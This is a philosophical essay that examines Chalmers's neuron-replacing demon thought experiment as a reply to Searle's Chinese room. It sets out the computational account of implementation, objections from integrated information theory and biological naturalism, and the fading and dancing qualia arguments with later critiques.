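# Chalmers's Neuron-Replacing Demons and the Chinese Room

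## Searle's Chinese room and the first demons

In chapter 9 of *The Conscious Mind* (drafted in 1995, published in 1996), the philosopher of mind David Chalmers uses a thought experiment to consider whether a system that only follows rules could be conscious. Tiny demons take over the work of a Chinese speaker's neurons, one neuron at a time, until billions of demons fill the skull. The demons then merge, with one taking on the work of two and later of many more, until a single demon dashes among billions of slips of paper, updating each by rule. Chalmers holds that this final stage is a copy of John Searle's Chinese room, and that the room would therefore have whatever experiences the brain had.

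Chalmers starts with a separate demon for each neuron, so that very little changes at any one step. The demons later merge until only one remains. A common shorthand, in which one demon replaces all the neurons, leaves out the first stage.

### The room and the replies to it

The Chinese room predates Chalmers's demons and comes from Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle was attacking what he called strong AI, the thesis that a computer with the right program literally understands things, and that its program explains how people understand them. His example was the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one such story, a man in a restaurant gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. Readers asked whether he ate it will say no, although no sentence in the story states this. Schank's programs could give such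 answers because they stored a "script" of what usually happens in restaurants.

Searle imagines doing the program's work by hand. He sits in a locked room, knowing no Chinese, and receives three batches of Chinese writing along with rules in English. The rules tell him how to match symbols by their shapes alone and which symbols to hand back. The people outside call the three batches the script, the story and the questions. They call the rules the program and the symbols he hands back the answers. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also gets stories and questions in English, which he understands, and answers those equally well. But he still understands none of the Chinese, although he has everything that a computer running the program would have.

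Searle infers that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a program has syntax (rules about the shapes of symbols) but no semantics (meanings). He argues that brains also have causal powers, by which their biology produces intentionality, the property that makes a thought about something. He allows that a different chemistry might have the same powers, but they would come from what that chemistry could cause, and a program alone would not supply them.

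Supporters of strong AI usually answer with the systems reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley. They grant that the man in the room understands no Chinese, but say that the whole system does. That system includes the man, the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Searle responds by imagining that the man memorizes the rules and symbols and does the calculations in his head, so that he can even work outdoors. The whole system is now inside him. He still doesn't understand any Chinese, so Searle argues that the system doesn't either.

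Searle anticipated the reply that the man now contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese, with little to do with each other. He answers that the two are not remotely alike, because the English one connects the word "hamburger" with hamburgers, while the Chinese one contains only rules about which squiggle follows which. He says the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that its answers would fool a native speaker, but whether good answers prove understanding is the point in dispute. If the right input, output and program were enough, the stomach might understand too, since it also processes information at some level of description.

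Defenders of the systems reply therefore need some reason beyond good answers to believe in a second mind. But Searle also needs to show that any mind inside the man would have to be the man's own, which those defenders deny. Otherwise, the man's honest report that he understands nothing doesn't settle the matter.

Of the replies Searle discusses, the brain simulator reply is closest to what Chalmers later proposed. In this version, the program simulates the actual sequence of neuron firings in a Chinese speaker's brain instead of using a script about restaurants. Defenders of the reply argue that if we deny that this machine understands Chinese, we would have to deny that the speaker does too. Searle first remarks that this is an odd thing for a believer in strong AI to say, since the appeal of strong AI was that we could learn how the mind works without learning how the brain works.

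Searle then has the man operate an elaborate set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. The rule book tells him which valves to turn, and after the right "firings" the Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that the two together don't either, since the man could in principle do all the firings in his imagination. In Searle's view, the simulation copies the formal structure of the neuron firings but not their power to produce mental states.

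The argument here depends heavily on the word "formal". Water running through valves in a pattern that matches the firing of neurons is a physical process, with causes and effects. Searle offers no independent test to show that they are the wrong causes and effects. He relies on our finding it absurd that plumbing could understand anything.

### From understanding to consciousness

Searle framed his argument in terms of understanding. Chalmers recasts it in terms of experience and splits its conclusion into two claims, that no program suffices for consciousness and that no program suffices for intentionality. Searle thinks the second follows from the first because intentionality requires consciousness. Others reject that link, and Chalmers believes many of them have replied to the wrong claim. Some, including Jerry Fodor, argue that the room merely lacks the right connections to the outside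 world. Others, such as Margaret Boden, explain intentionality in terms of procedures or functions. Chalmers says they may be right about meaning, but their replies don't make it more plausible that the room is conscious. But everyone can agree that if no program suffices for consciousness, the most interesting form of strong AI fails, and that if some program does suffice, Searle's argument fails.

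Searle accepted the wider scope. Answering his first critics, he said he could have made the same argument about pains, tickles or anxiety. He chose understanding because AI researchers discussed it more and he wanted to attack them where they thought they were strongest.

A proof that the room is conscious would not prove that it understands Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the example of a robot that might have the consciousness of a dog without understanding any language. Chalmers partly addresses this problem by arguing that the room would have the same experiences as the original speaker, including the experience of understanding Chinese. He sets aside the question of whether having that experience amounts to understanding.

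His version of strong AI is accordingly the thesis that, for some computations, carrying them out is enough for a mind and for conscious experience. Three further terms do most of the work in his defence of it:

- Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels.
- Functional organization is the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts, inputs and outputs, whatever material the parts consist of.
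- The principle of organizational invariance is Chalmers's claim that any system with the same fine-grained functional organization as a conscious system, and in the corresponding state, has experiences of exactly the same kind.

The principle concerns natural possibility, meaning what the laws of our world allow. Chalmers thinks one can conceive, without contradiction, of a perfect functional copy of a person that has no experience, but he denies that our world could contain one. The usual target of the Chinese room is the functionalist who defines mental states by their causal roles. Chalmers instead holds that a law of nature connects organization to experience, rather than a definition.

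Chalmers also thought that the argument over the systems reply had reached an impasse. One side holds that the man and the paper together are conscious, the other finds this ridiculous, and it is hard to see what either could say next. The tone of the exchange supports his view. Searle wrote that he felt somewhat embarrassed even to answer the systems reply, and that he could hardly imagine anyone outside the grip of an ideology finding it plausible. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett, who endorsed the reply in their anthology *The Mind's I*, held in The New York Review of Books that Searle had misunderstood it. To get past the impasse, Chalmers starts with something both sides accept as conscious, an ordinary working brain, and asks whether experience could be lost on the way from there to the room.

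### Earlier demons

In his endnotes, Chalmers credits the philosopher John Haugeland (1980) with the idea that the person in the Chinese room is like a demon running around inside a head, and Hofstadter (1981) with the idea of a spectrum of cases between a brain and the room.

In a commentary published with Searle's *Minds, Brains and Programs*, Haugeland imagined a Chinese-speaking woman whose neurons no longer pass signals to one another. Searle describes a thin coating that stops the neurons from firing, while Hofstadter, in his (1981) reflections on the paper in *The Mind's I*, describes neurons that can no longer send neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry a signal across a synapse. A demon small and fast enough to reach every synapse in time stimulates each receiving neuron as the missing signal would have, so her brain runs as it would if she were healthy. As Searle reports the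 argument, Haugeland concluded that she would understand Chinese even though none of her neurons had the right causal powers. Those powers would belong to the demon, who understands only English.

Searle called the argument genuinely original and disputed only its last step. He replied that the woman's neurons still have the right causal powers and "just need some help from the demon". He argued that a demon who reproduces the causes at a low enough level, rather than merely describing them, will also reproduce their effects, including intentionality. He added that if someone has to massage his head to wake him in the morning, that does not show that his brain lacks the capacity for consciousness.

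Hofstadter thought Searle had unwittingly accepted the systems reply by giving this answer. In the Chinese room, Searle had wanted everyone to focus on the man with the rule book and disregard any claims made in the Chinese answers, but in the woman's case he listened to her and ignored the demon, who might well protest that she was a puppet he worked by tickling. To show how closely the two cases are related, Hofstadter described a device with five knobs, each controlling one feature of an imagined simulation of a mind.

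| Knob | Searle's room | Haugeland's demon |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Paper and symbols | Neurons and chemicals |
| Level of detail | Concepts and ideas | Firing of neurons |
| Physical size | A room | A brain |
| The demon | Human-sized | Tiny |
| Speed | One operation every few seconds | Fast enough to keep up with a living brain |

In another setting, the woman's brain is the size of the Earth and everything runs more slowly, so the demon can be an ordinary person working at an ordinary pace. Hofstadter saw no reason the woman should stop understanding when only size and speed had changed. He thought size and speed also explain much of the room's intuitive appeal, since it is hard to identify with a speaker who answers once a century.

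He also objected to the scale of what Searle asks us to picture. A program that could pass as a Chinese speaker would fill millions or billions of pages, which no human could memorize. Nearly all of the understanding would be in those pages, and practically none in the demon.

Searle replied in 1982, in a review of the anthology for The New York Review of Books. He agreed that no normal person could perform the feat of memory but called this irrelevant, because syntax alone does not yield semantics. He also agreed that the woman obviously understands Chinese if the demon fully restores her brain's powers. But he argued that her case involves the specific causal powers of a human brain, whereas the systems reply extends to systems made of any substance.

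That answer is consistent. Hofstadter changes the brain's size, its speed and the demon, but he keeps the neurons, and the material is all that matters to Searle. Chalmers's last scene changes the material by combining the paper used in Searle's room with the neuron-by-neuron detail of Haugeland's case. Discussion of the demon also continued in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, the journal that had published Searle's article. In 1982 it published Steven Savitt's commentary "Searle's demon and the brain simulator" and a further response by Searle, "The Chinese room revisited".

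Zenon Pylyshyn, another of the 1980 commentators, had already imagined replacing the brain's material, without any demon. In his thought experiment, computer chips replace more and more of your brain cells, and each chip keeps the input-output function of the cell it replaces. Pylyshyn suggested that, on Searle's view, you would in all likelihood go on speaking exactly as you do now, except that you would "eventually stop meaning anything by it". He thought this was an astonishing thing to believe.

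Searle protested that Pylyshyn had misstated him. He had offered no a priori proof that a system of chips could not have intentionality, and he thought experiments would have to settle whether silicon could take over the electrochemical work of damaged brain tissue. He objected to the claim that the chips must have intentionality because of their program, which would mean that water pipes or paper clips running the same program had it too. He found it evident that water pipes and toilet paper lack the necessary powers, but he called this an empirical claim. If it is, Chalmers's later argument about what the laws of our world allow bears directly on it.

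Hofstadter quoted Pylyshyn's passage and pointed out that Searle gives no clear way to tell when, during the replacement, genuine meaning or the genuine "you" has vanished from the system. On its own, this is only a demand for a criterion, and Searle could answer that a boundary may exist even if nobody can find it. Chalmers's question is harder to dismiss. He asks what experience would be like for the person halfway through the replacement.

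## From brain to room, step by step

Chalmers can ask that question only if every stage between the brain and the room has the same functional organization. If the organization changed along the way, a loss of experience would not count against the principle of organizational invariance. He therefore needs a precise account of when a brain and a demon with a pile of paper have the same organization, and he takes it from the theory of computation.

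### When a physical system implements a computation

A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a finite set of inputs, internal states and outputs. A table gives the next state and the output for every combination of input and current state. Each state is a label without parts, so the machine is a poor model of a brain, where each of billions of neurons has its own state.

Chalmers uses a richer machine, the combinatorial-state automaton (CSA). Its state is a list of elements, [S1, S2, ..., Sn], each of which can take a finite number of values. Its inputs and outputs are lists too. Each element has a rule that determines its next value from the current values of the elements and the inputs. A CSA for a brain would have one element for each neuron, and its rules would describe how each neuron responds to the others. If other parts of the brain matter, the CSA would include elements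 for them too.

Since a CSA is a mathematical object, Chalmers also has to say when a physical system implements one. We must be able to divide the system's internal state into components and map the states of each component onto the values of one element, with similar mappings for inputs and outputs. For every rule, whenever the system's state and input match the rule's starting point, they must reliably cause the system to enter the state and produce the output that the rule prescribes. Chalmers adds that each element should correspond to a separate region of the system. Otherwise, a single dial with eight positions might count as three on-off switches.

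This test is hard to pass, because the system must be disposed to make the correct transitions even from states it never enters. For a CSA with 1,000 elements and ten possible values for each, Chalmers puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states has the right causal relations at less than one in (10^1000)^(10^1000). This estimate is part of his answer to Searle's claim that whether a system is computing depends on the observer.

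On this account, having a certain functional organization is almost exactly the same as implementing the matching CSA. If the principle of organizational invariance is true, anything that implements the CSA of a conscious brain has the same experiences as that brain, and strong AI follows. Chalmers notes that this assumes a finite number of parts with a finite number of states can capture everything relevant in the brain.

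### From one speaker to one demon

The sequence begins with a Chinese speaker who is looking at a red apple and has experiences of both red and understanding Chinese. The program is a CSA that describes this person's brain neuron by neuron.

Each demon who replaces a neuron waits for stimulation from the neighbouring cells, works out what the missing neuron would have done, and stimulates the next cells in the same way, so the remaining neurons receive the same signals as before. Once every neuron has been replaced, the demons signal to one another and still receive sensory inputs and control the muscles. In reply to the objection that billions of demons would not fit in a skull, Chalmers suggests putting them outside it with radio equipment.

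In the first merger, one demon takes over the work of two neighbouring demons and records each neuron's state on a slip of paper at that neuron's location. He updates each slip based on the signals from nearby demons and what is written on the other slip. After the last merger, the remaining demon updates every slip in the same way, based on the slips around it and any sensory input.

Chalmers claims that the causal relations between the neurons survive these steps, first as relations between demons and finally as relations between slips. In the last stage, a slip affects the demon, who affects another slip. Chalmers grants that the demon mediates these relations, "but they are causal relations nevertheless". He thinks anyone watching the process sped up would see a whir of interaction matching the whir among the neurons.

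A lone demon would have to work very fast. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, puts the number of neurons at 10^11, so a demon who had to update every slip once a millisecond would make a hundred trillion updates a second. But a CSA doesn't specify how long its steps take, so a slow demon implements it as well as a fast one. Chalmers accepts that billiard balls that slowly copied the causal pattern of a hurricane would not be a hurricane, because a hurricane depends partly on velocity. But he argues that experience depends on organization alone.

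He also calls the demon a mere "causal facilitator". The demon's consciousness contributes nothing to how the system works, though it tempts people to look for the Chinese speaker's experiences in him. Chalmers says that a simple lookup table could do the demon's job by listing, for each neuron, the next state that follows from each combination of its neighbours' states. A table that listed a Chinese answer for every possible question would not implement the CSA, because it would have no separate record for each neuron. Even the smaller table needs some mechanism to read the slips, find the right row and write down the result, so replacing the demon removes the mind from the middle of the system but not the intermediary that carries every influence from slip to slip.

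### A brain with three cells

A very small network makes it possible to check how much of the organization survives. Suppose that a brain has three cells, A, B and C, each either on (1) or off (0). At every tick all three change together, by these rules:

- A′ = C, so A takes the value C had before.
- B′ = A, so B takes the value A had before.
- C′ = A or B, so C turns on if either A or B was on.

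If only A is on at the start, the network runs from (1,0,0) to (0,1,1), then (1,0,1), then (1,1,1), where it stays.

With one demon for each of the three cells, the run is the same. At each tick, A's demon signals to B's and C's, B's demon signals to C's, and C's demon signals to A's. Then all three update.

One demon now takes over both A and B, with a slip of paper for each. He and C's demon exchange signals before either changes anything. Then he has to rewrite B's slip before A's, because B's new value depends on A's old one. If he does, (1,0,0) still becomes (0,1,1).

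The difficulty appears when a single demon has all three slips. If he updates them in the order A, B, C, he first copies C's 0 onto A's slip. This erases the 1 he needs to update B and C, and the whole network stops firing.

| Tick | Original network | Lone demon overwriting A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1,0,0) | (1,0,0) |
| 1 | (0,1,1) | (0,0,0) |
| 2 | (1,0,1) | (0,0,0) |
| 3 | (1,1,1) | (0,0,0) |

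Changing the order does not solve the problem. The order B, A, C reproduces this run, but an implementation has to get every transition right, and from (0,1,0) this order leads to (0,0,0) instead of (0,0,1). None of the six possible orders works from every starting state, because A and C depend on each other. Whichever the demon overwrites first, the other loses the value it needed.

A second set of slips would solve this. The demon reads from the original set, writes the new values on the spare set, and copies them back at the end of the round. In this network he could manage with one spare slip, by noting C's old value and then updating C, B and A in that order. Either way he needs storage that the three cells did not have, and the many feedback loops in brains create the same need. Chalmers describes one slip for each neuron and no spares.

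This extra store only slightly weakens Chalmers's argument. A real brain has something similar, since a signal travelling down a nerve fibre still carries the old state of a neuron that has already changed. The demon's system also passes the test for implementing the CSA, provided we read the slips only at the end of each round. While the demon copies (0,1,1) over (1,0,0), the slips briefly show (0,0,0) and (0,1,0), which are not part of the original run. Tampering also has the right effects. If someone changes A's slip from 1 to 0 at the start of the first round, B and C both end the round at 0 instead of 1, as they would have in the network.

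The larger change is that the elements no longer act on each other directly. In the original network, C acts on A, A acts on B and C, and B acts on C. In the last stage, all four influences run through the demon. If B gets stuck in the original network, A and C can still affect each other, but if the demon stops, everything stops. The last stage therefore preserves how each value depends on earlier values but loses the separate physical connections that produced this dependence. Chalmers defines functional organization in terms of dependence, so by his definition the room keeps the network's functional organization. An opponent can reply that the definition leaves out something consciousness requires.

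### Everything passes through the demon

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives this reply in mathematical form. According to the theory, a system's consciousness depends on its power to affect itself and be affected by itself. A quantity called φs measures how far a set of units has this power as a whole, based on the division of the set that makes the least difference. If some division makes no difference, φs is zero. The set with the highest φs is a complex. The next complex is found among the remaining units, so complexes never overlap. Under the theory, only a complex can be conscious. A second quantity, Φ, adds up the causal structure inside a complex and measures how much consciousness it has.

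Findlay, Marshall and colleagues applied integrated information theory to a simple system of on-off units and to a basic computer that simulates it in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024). Four of them describe the design in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (2025). The target system has four units, P, Q, R and S. The computer has 117 units and takes eight updates to work out each step of the target, after which it goes through the same sequence of states indefinitely.

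This computer closely resembles the last stage of Chalmers's sequence. Its data registers hold the current values of P, Q, R and S, as the slips do. Its program and instruction registers hold the target's rules, and a multiplexer, a circuit that selects among signals, combines them with the current values as the demon does. Buffer units, like the spare slips, then hold the new values until a clock lets them into the data registers.

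The four target units form a single complex with a Φ that is high for its size, but the computer as a whole has a φs of zero and breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. When the researchers chose a different four-unit target, its causal structure was substantially different, while the computer's stayed simple and much the same. Grouping the computer's parts into larger units did not help, partly because its architecture has bottlenecks through which causal interactions must pass. Marshall and colleagues argue that a larger computer of this type would break up in the same way, however complex the system it simulated. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer might simulate our behaviour, possibly even by simulating our neurons, without having our experience.

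If the theory is right, Chalmers's principle is false. The computer has a separate register for each unit of the target and updates it correctly, so it appears to implement the target's CSA. Other examples from the same research programme threaten the principle less. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three systems of three on-off units that go through equivalent sequences of states but differ in Φ. Their units are connected differently and so follow different rules, which means Chalmers would already count the systems as having different organizations.

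The calculation does not show that the theory is right. The theory's defenders point to a measure of brain complexity, inspired by the theory, that reliably distinguishes conscious from unconscious states in sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury. But this evidence comes only from brains whose neurons have their own connections, so it does not show whether experience would survive if the same influences passed through a hub.

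The theory also allows neurons to be replaced. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are. But the trouble for Chalmers may start even before the demons merge, because his demons are conscious agents, so each presumably contains a complex of its own. Since complexes cannot overlap, the crowd of demons could form a single mind only if its φs were higher than that of any demon in it. On this theory a demon's consciousness matters after all, and Chalmers would do better to use lookup tables from the start.

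In 1996, Chalmers answered worries about a hub by saying that mediated causation is still causation. He says the same of an ordinary computer simulating a brain, where each neuron has a memory location and the voltages at these locations affect one another in the same pattern as the neurons do. This is true, but Tononi can agree with it. In *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?* (2015), he and Christof Koch grant that the physical computer is just as real as the brain but deny that it has the right causal powers. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes this as a disagreement about levels of description, since an algorithm is more abstract than the causal structure of the hardware that runs it.

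Chalmers's better answer is that the demons also merge gradually. If a shared hub destroys experience, experience must fade or vanish as they merge, while the person goes on talking about the red apple as before. In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) used this argument against integrated information theory. Because swapping each neuron for a chip in the same place might leave the brain's feedback connections intact, he imagined moving the neurons one at a time to an external computer, along with the connections between those already moved. Φ should then fall to almost zero.

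Shanahan imagines a simulation of Tononi himself, who would insist that he was conscious for reasons that match the original's step by step. Shanahan points out that Φ plays no causal role in what either of them says, so it is hard to see why the original should be more entitled to his certainty. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) defends the theory against a related challenge by arguing that healthy adults can validate their reports by first-person experience, and that a substituted system would lack this validation. But the substitute would claim to have made the same check, so this answer helps only those who already think that the substitute has no experience.

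### What a demon would have to copy

The hub objection allows that a demon can do a neuron's job, but others doubt that anything except a neuron can. Citing the neuroscientist Anil Seth, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* describes biological naturalism as the claim that consciousness needs an organic, living substrate. Living things keep their internal conditions stable, turn food into energy and sense the state of their own bodies. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* notes that a simulation can represent these processes without physically carrying them out, but that this difference alone does not show that biology is necessary, since a physically different process may perform a similar function.

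The objection is most awkward for the early stages of the sequence. Neurons do more than pass electrical pulses across synapses. They respond to hormones, temperature and local electric fields, they release gases such as nitric oxide that diffuse through surrounding tissue, and their activity changes blood flow. A demon who handled only the pulses would deprive neighbouring neurons of some of these influences, and their behaviour might change. He could release nitric oxide too, but he may have many other functions to reproduce, and a replacement that performed all of them might turn out to be another living cell.

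Chalmers can extend his model by adding elements to the CSA for other kinds of cell, for parts of a neuron, or for the amount of a gas in each tiny region of the brain. He also argues that a finite number of values is enough, because background noise in the brain swamps very small differences. If noise hides everything below one part in 10^10, a simulation accurate to one part in 10^20 loses nothing that the brain could reliably use. It may behave differently from the brain on a given occasion, but only as the brain might have behaved with slightly different noise. This is a good argument that a simulation could have the same abilities as the brain, but it gives no independent reason to think that abilities are all that matters to experience.

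When critics say that no silicon part could do what a neuron does, Chalmers replies that this would not affect the principle of organizational invariance, which covers only systems that share the brain's organization. If silicon systems cannot share it, they are irrelevant to whether the principle is true. He gives the same answer to Searle's suggestion that silicon implants might slowly paralyse the patient.

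This is a sound defence of the principle, but it weakens an argument meant to reach the Chinese room. The principle could be true even if only brains made of living cells ever had the right organization. It would then not apply to demons or slips of paper, and the room might have no experience at all. Chalmers therefore also needs the premise that a demon and some paper can share the brain's organization. Computability does not quite establish this premise. A slip can record how much nitric oxide there is at some point in the brain, which may be enough for the last stage, but in the intermediate stages the record does not affect the living neurons next to it.

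In the silicon version of the story, Chalmers gives each chip tiny devices that convert chemical signals into digital ones and back. Once chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons, they no longer need the devices between them, so the devices remain only at the border with living tissue. He adds that if replacement proved impossible for some technical reason, such as a lack of space, it would surely be possible between some other systems. He thinks it would be arbitrary for the principle to hold only for those systems.

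That answers someone who objects only that the demons could not keep up with the neurons' chemistry. A biological naturalist may instead object that metabolism matters in itself, not only through the signals it affects. They could grant that the demons copy every element and rule of the CSA and still expect experience to disappear with the last living cells.

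## Why experience should survive the replacement

Chalmers gives two arguments, fading qualia and dancing qualia, that experience is very unlikely to disappear if the demons copy every element and rule. In each, he supposes that experience can change while functional organization stays the same, then derives a consequence that is hard to believe.

Chalmers offers the fading and dancing qualia arguments as plausibility arguments, not proofs. They concern what the laws of nature allow, and he grants that one can probably describe fading or dancing experience without contradiction. He compares them to Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment that describes a case every interpretation of quantum mechanics has to account for, but does not show which interpretation is right.

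### Fading qualia

Applied to the demons, the fading argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that the final room, with one demon and billions of slips, has no experience, although it has the same functional organization as the Chinese speaker.
2. A long series of systems links the speaker to the room. Each differs only slightly from the one before, and all have the same organization.
3. Somewhere in the series, experience must either vanish at a single step or fade over many steps.
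4. It is very unlikely to vanish at a single step.
5. It is also very unlikely to fade, because some system in the middle would then be conscious and rational, yet wrong about nearly everything it felt.
6. The room therefore very probably has experience.

If premise 4 were false, a demon who took over one more neuron could wipe out a whole field of vivid experience. Chalmers says that no known fundamental law contains a jump like this, and that it would be arbitrary for the jump to happen at any particular point. A demon could also take over a neuron's connections one at a time, and then the takeover of a single connection would have to wipe out the experience.

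Some physical systems change drastically after a tiny change in one quantity. Chalmers replies that even there the dependence is continuous, so experience would pass through intermediate values and thus fade. Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025) discusses an attempt by Sebastián and Martínez to avoid this conclusion. They imagine that the vividness of experience, H, changes at the rate LH + H³ − H⁵, where L depends on the number of active neurons. H can hold steady above zero only if L equals H⁴ − H², which has a minimum of −1/4, reached when H is about 0.71. If L drops below −1/4, H falls to zero. Mogensen objects that they give no reason to think experience obeys such an equation. H would also pass through every intermediate value as it fell, so the subject's experience would still fade, though perhaps only briefly.

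Chalmers calls a subject halfway through the replacement Joe. In the original version, Joe is at a noisy basketball game, and silicon chips have replaced many of his neurons. In the demon version, he is looking at the red apple. He says that it is bright red, because his organization is the same as the speaker's, but he sees a faded pink. Many shades that he calls different look the same to him. He describes a distant rumble as a loud noise and the mildest twinge as a "throbbing headache". If beliefs depend on functional organization, he also believes everything he says.

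Experience also fades in ordinary life, such as when we fall asleep, but then our functioning changes with it. A drowsy person does not usually believe that he is wide awake and having intense experiences. Joe's functioning is unchanged, and he can still sort objects by shades that look identical to him. Chalmers thinks Joe's case conflicts with the empirical regularity that conscious beings who can think about their experiences generally judge them correctly unless they are distracted or irrational.

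The argument resembles the ancient paradox in which someone removes grains from a heap one at a time and "proves" that a single grain is still a heap. But Chalmers does not assume that one replacement can never matter. He accepts that there could be a continuum between experience and its absence, and objects only to what experience would be like in the intermediate cases.

### How wrong could Joe be?

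In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle described a patient whose experience shrinks as doctors put silicon into his brain. They hold up a red object and ask what he sees. He wants to cry out that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice say, outside his control, that he sees a red object. Unlike Joe, who is mistaken, this patient knows what is happening to him but cannot make his body report it.

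Chalmers answers that nothing in the system could hold the patient's new belief. The remaining neurons fire exactly as they would in the healthy brain, where they supported thoughts about a basketball game. For the same firing to support horror instead, the silicon would have to affect the neurons in some strange way that never showed up in their activity. Unlike the silicon, the demons have minds, and one of them might well think, "This man is going blind." But the demon having that thought would not give the patient the belief.

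Searle could say that part of the patient's brain is now silicon, and that beliefs depend on material as well as organization. He would then have to explain how the new material produces a new belief that fits the patient's situation so well, along with amazement and a wish to cry out, without changing any signals. Chalmers has the stronger argument here. Searle would do better to drop the example of the horrified patient and accept that Joe is wrong about his own experience.

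People with Anton syndrome, who are blind but insist that they can see, are wrong in a similar way. Chalmers replies that their belief-forming processes are impaired, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone. According to Mogensen, Ned Block argues that Joe is impaired too, because the processes he uses for introspection misfire completely. Chalmers counts Joe as healthy because his functional organization is normal, but this assumes that normal organization guarantees healthy introspection, which is part of what Chalmers needs to show.

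In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), Eric Schwitzgebel asks why a doubter should trust the altered subject's report, since the processes that lead to it would produce it whether or not any consciousness remained. In *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025), he argues that the replacements would perfectly mimic whatever inputs introspection normally uses, which makes this "exactly the sort of case where introspection should fail".

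This is a good objection to one of Chalmers's claims. He imagines having a replacement circuit installed in his own head and reporting that nothing has changed. He says this would not be a proof, but that the evidence would be hard to dispute seriously. In fact it would be no evidence either way. If he is certain to give the same report whether his experience survives or not, hearing it should not alter anyone's odds:

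odds after the report = odds before × (1 ÷ 1)

*Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel, 2021) finds a similar "audience problem" in Schneider's chip test, which also relies on what people notice after chips replace parts of their brains. Anyone who thinks the test is necessary because they have doubts about a system's architecture should doubt the result for similar reasons.

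The fading argument requires only that a conscious, rational being is unlikely to be as wrong as Joe is, so we don't have to believe Joe himself. Schwitzgebel's own views give this some support. In another post, from July 2025, he says that introspection can reliably reveal an intense headache or a bright red shape near the centre of vision, but is much less reliable about experiences outside our attention. Joe is wrong about the things that introspection is supposed to get right. But all the evidence that introspection is reliable comes from people with ordinary brains. To apply it to Joe, we have to assume that the change of material leaves the link between experience and judgment intact, which is much of what a doubter denies.

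### Vague boundaries

Mogensen accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that conscious subjects judge their experiences well. He tries to show that the series need not contain anyone like Joe. His response depends on two assumptions:

- Consciousness has vague boundaries, so there can be cases where it is indeterminate whether a system is conscious.
- Conscious brain activity is holistic. The parts of the brain that encode particular experiences, such as seeing red, produce experience only as parts of a larger pattern that binds them together.

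He then supposes that each overall experience is identical to a certain large-scale pattern of brain activity. As the replacement proceeds, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold. It eventually becomes indeterminate whether a bronze of Aristotle stands on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of anyone else there.

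On this view, halfway through the replacement it is indeterminate whether the subject has the speaker's vivid experience of the apple, but determinate that he has no other experience, so he never sees a faded pink. If the series ends with demons and slips of paper, it eventually becomes determinate that the skull contains no brain activity, and so no experience.

To see why holism is needed, suppose the demons first replace only the neurons that handle vision. Without holism, we might expect the subject to hear and feel touch normally but have no visual experience, while still describing the apple. He would then be making the same error as Joe. With holism, the remaining neurons cannot produce hearing and touch by themselves, so all his experiences become indeterminate together.

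Mogensen points out that Chalmers himself accepts a form of holism. A defender of the fading argument could reject holism, perhaps because activity in one region at the back of the brain seems enough for visual experience. But such activity might not be available for report, so healthy people might have experiences that they cannot judge correctly. That would undermine the regularity the fading argument depends on.

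Chalmers could instead deny that consciousness can be vague, since he finds it intuitive that a system either has some experience or has none. Mogensen replies that "brain activity" is obviously vague, so anyone who identifies consciousness with brain activity has reason to reject that intuition. Evolution also makes it hard to believe in a sharp boundary between conscious and unconscious life.

A better reply is that Mogensen needs an unusual kind of borderline case. We can perhaps imagine it being unclear whether a very simple animal or a person falling asleep has some dim feeling. But Mogensen's subject is on the border between a full, vivid experience and no experience at all, with nothing dim in between.

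Mogensen answers part of this with a comparison. If someone writes a sentence about a person's bright yellow socks again and again, pressing more lightly each time, the writing grows faint, but it still describes bright yellow socks until no sentence remains. Similarly, whatever carries an experience might decay while its content stays vivid. Mogensen uses this comparison to defend even a sudden loss of experience, for readers who think that every vague word has a sharp but unknown cut-off. The comparison makes his account coherent, and so weakens the claim that every alternative to survival is absurd. But it gives people who doubt that experience is a pattern of brain activity no reason to accept that it is.

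### Dancing qualia

Even if the fading argument succeeds, the room's experiences might differ from the speaker's. The apple might look blue to the room. The systems in between might then see colours between red and blue, without being wrong about how vivid their experiences were or how many shades they could tell apart. The dancing argument is meant to exclude this as well:

1. Suppose that the speaker and a functional isomorph of the speaker have clearly different experiences, such as red and blue.
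2. Replace the speaker's neurons a tenth at a time. Ten unnoticeable changes cannot lead from red to blue, so two neighbouring systems must differ noticeably in experience, although they differ in no more than a tenth of their parts.
3. Take the part in which they differ, and put both versions of it in one head, with a switch that connects either version to the rest of the brain.
4. Each time someone flips the switch, the subject's experience changes from one kind to the other.
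5. The functional organization stays the same, so the subject notices nothing, even while paying full attention to the apple.
6. This is extremely implausible, so the supposition in step 1 is probably false.

The second circuit can contain chips, many demons, or one demon with slips of paper. The argument also works against the view that experience would be completely absent. In that version, the switch moves the subject between vivid and faint experiences.

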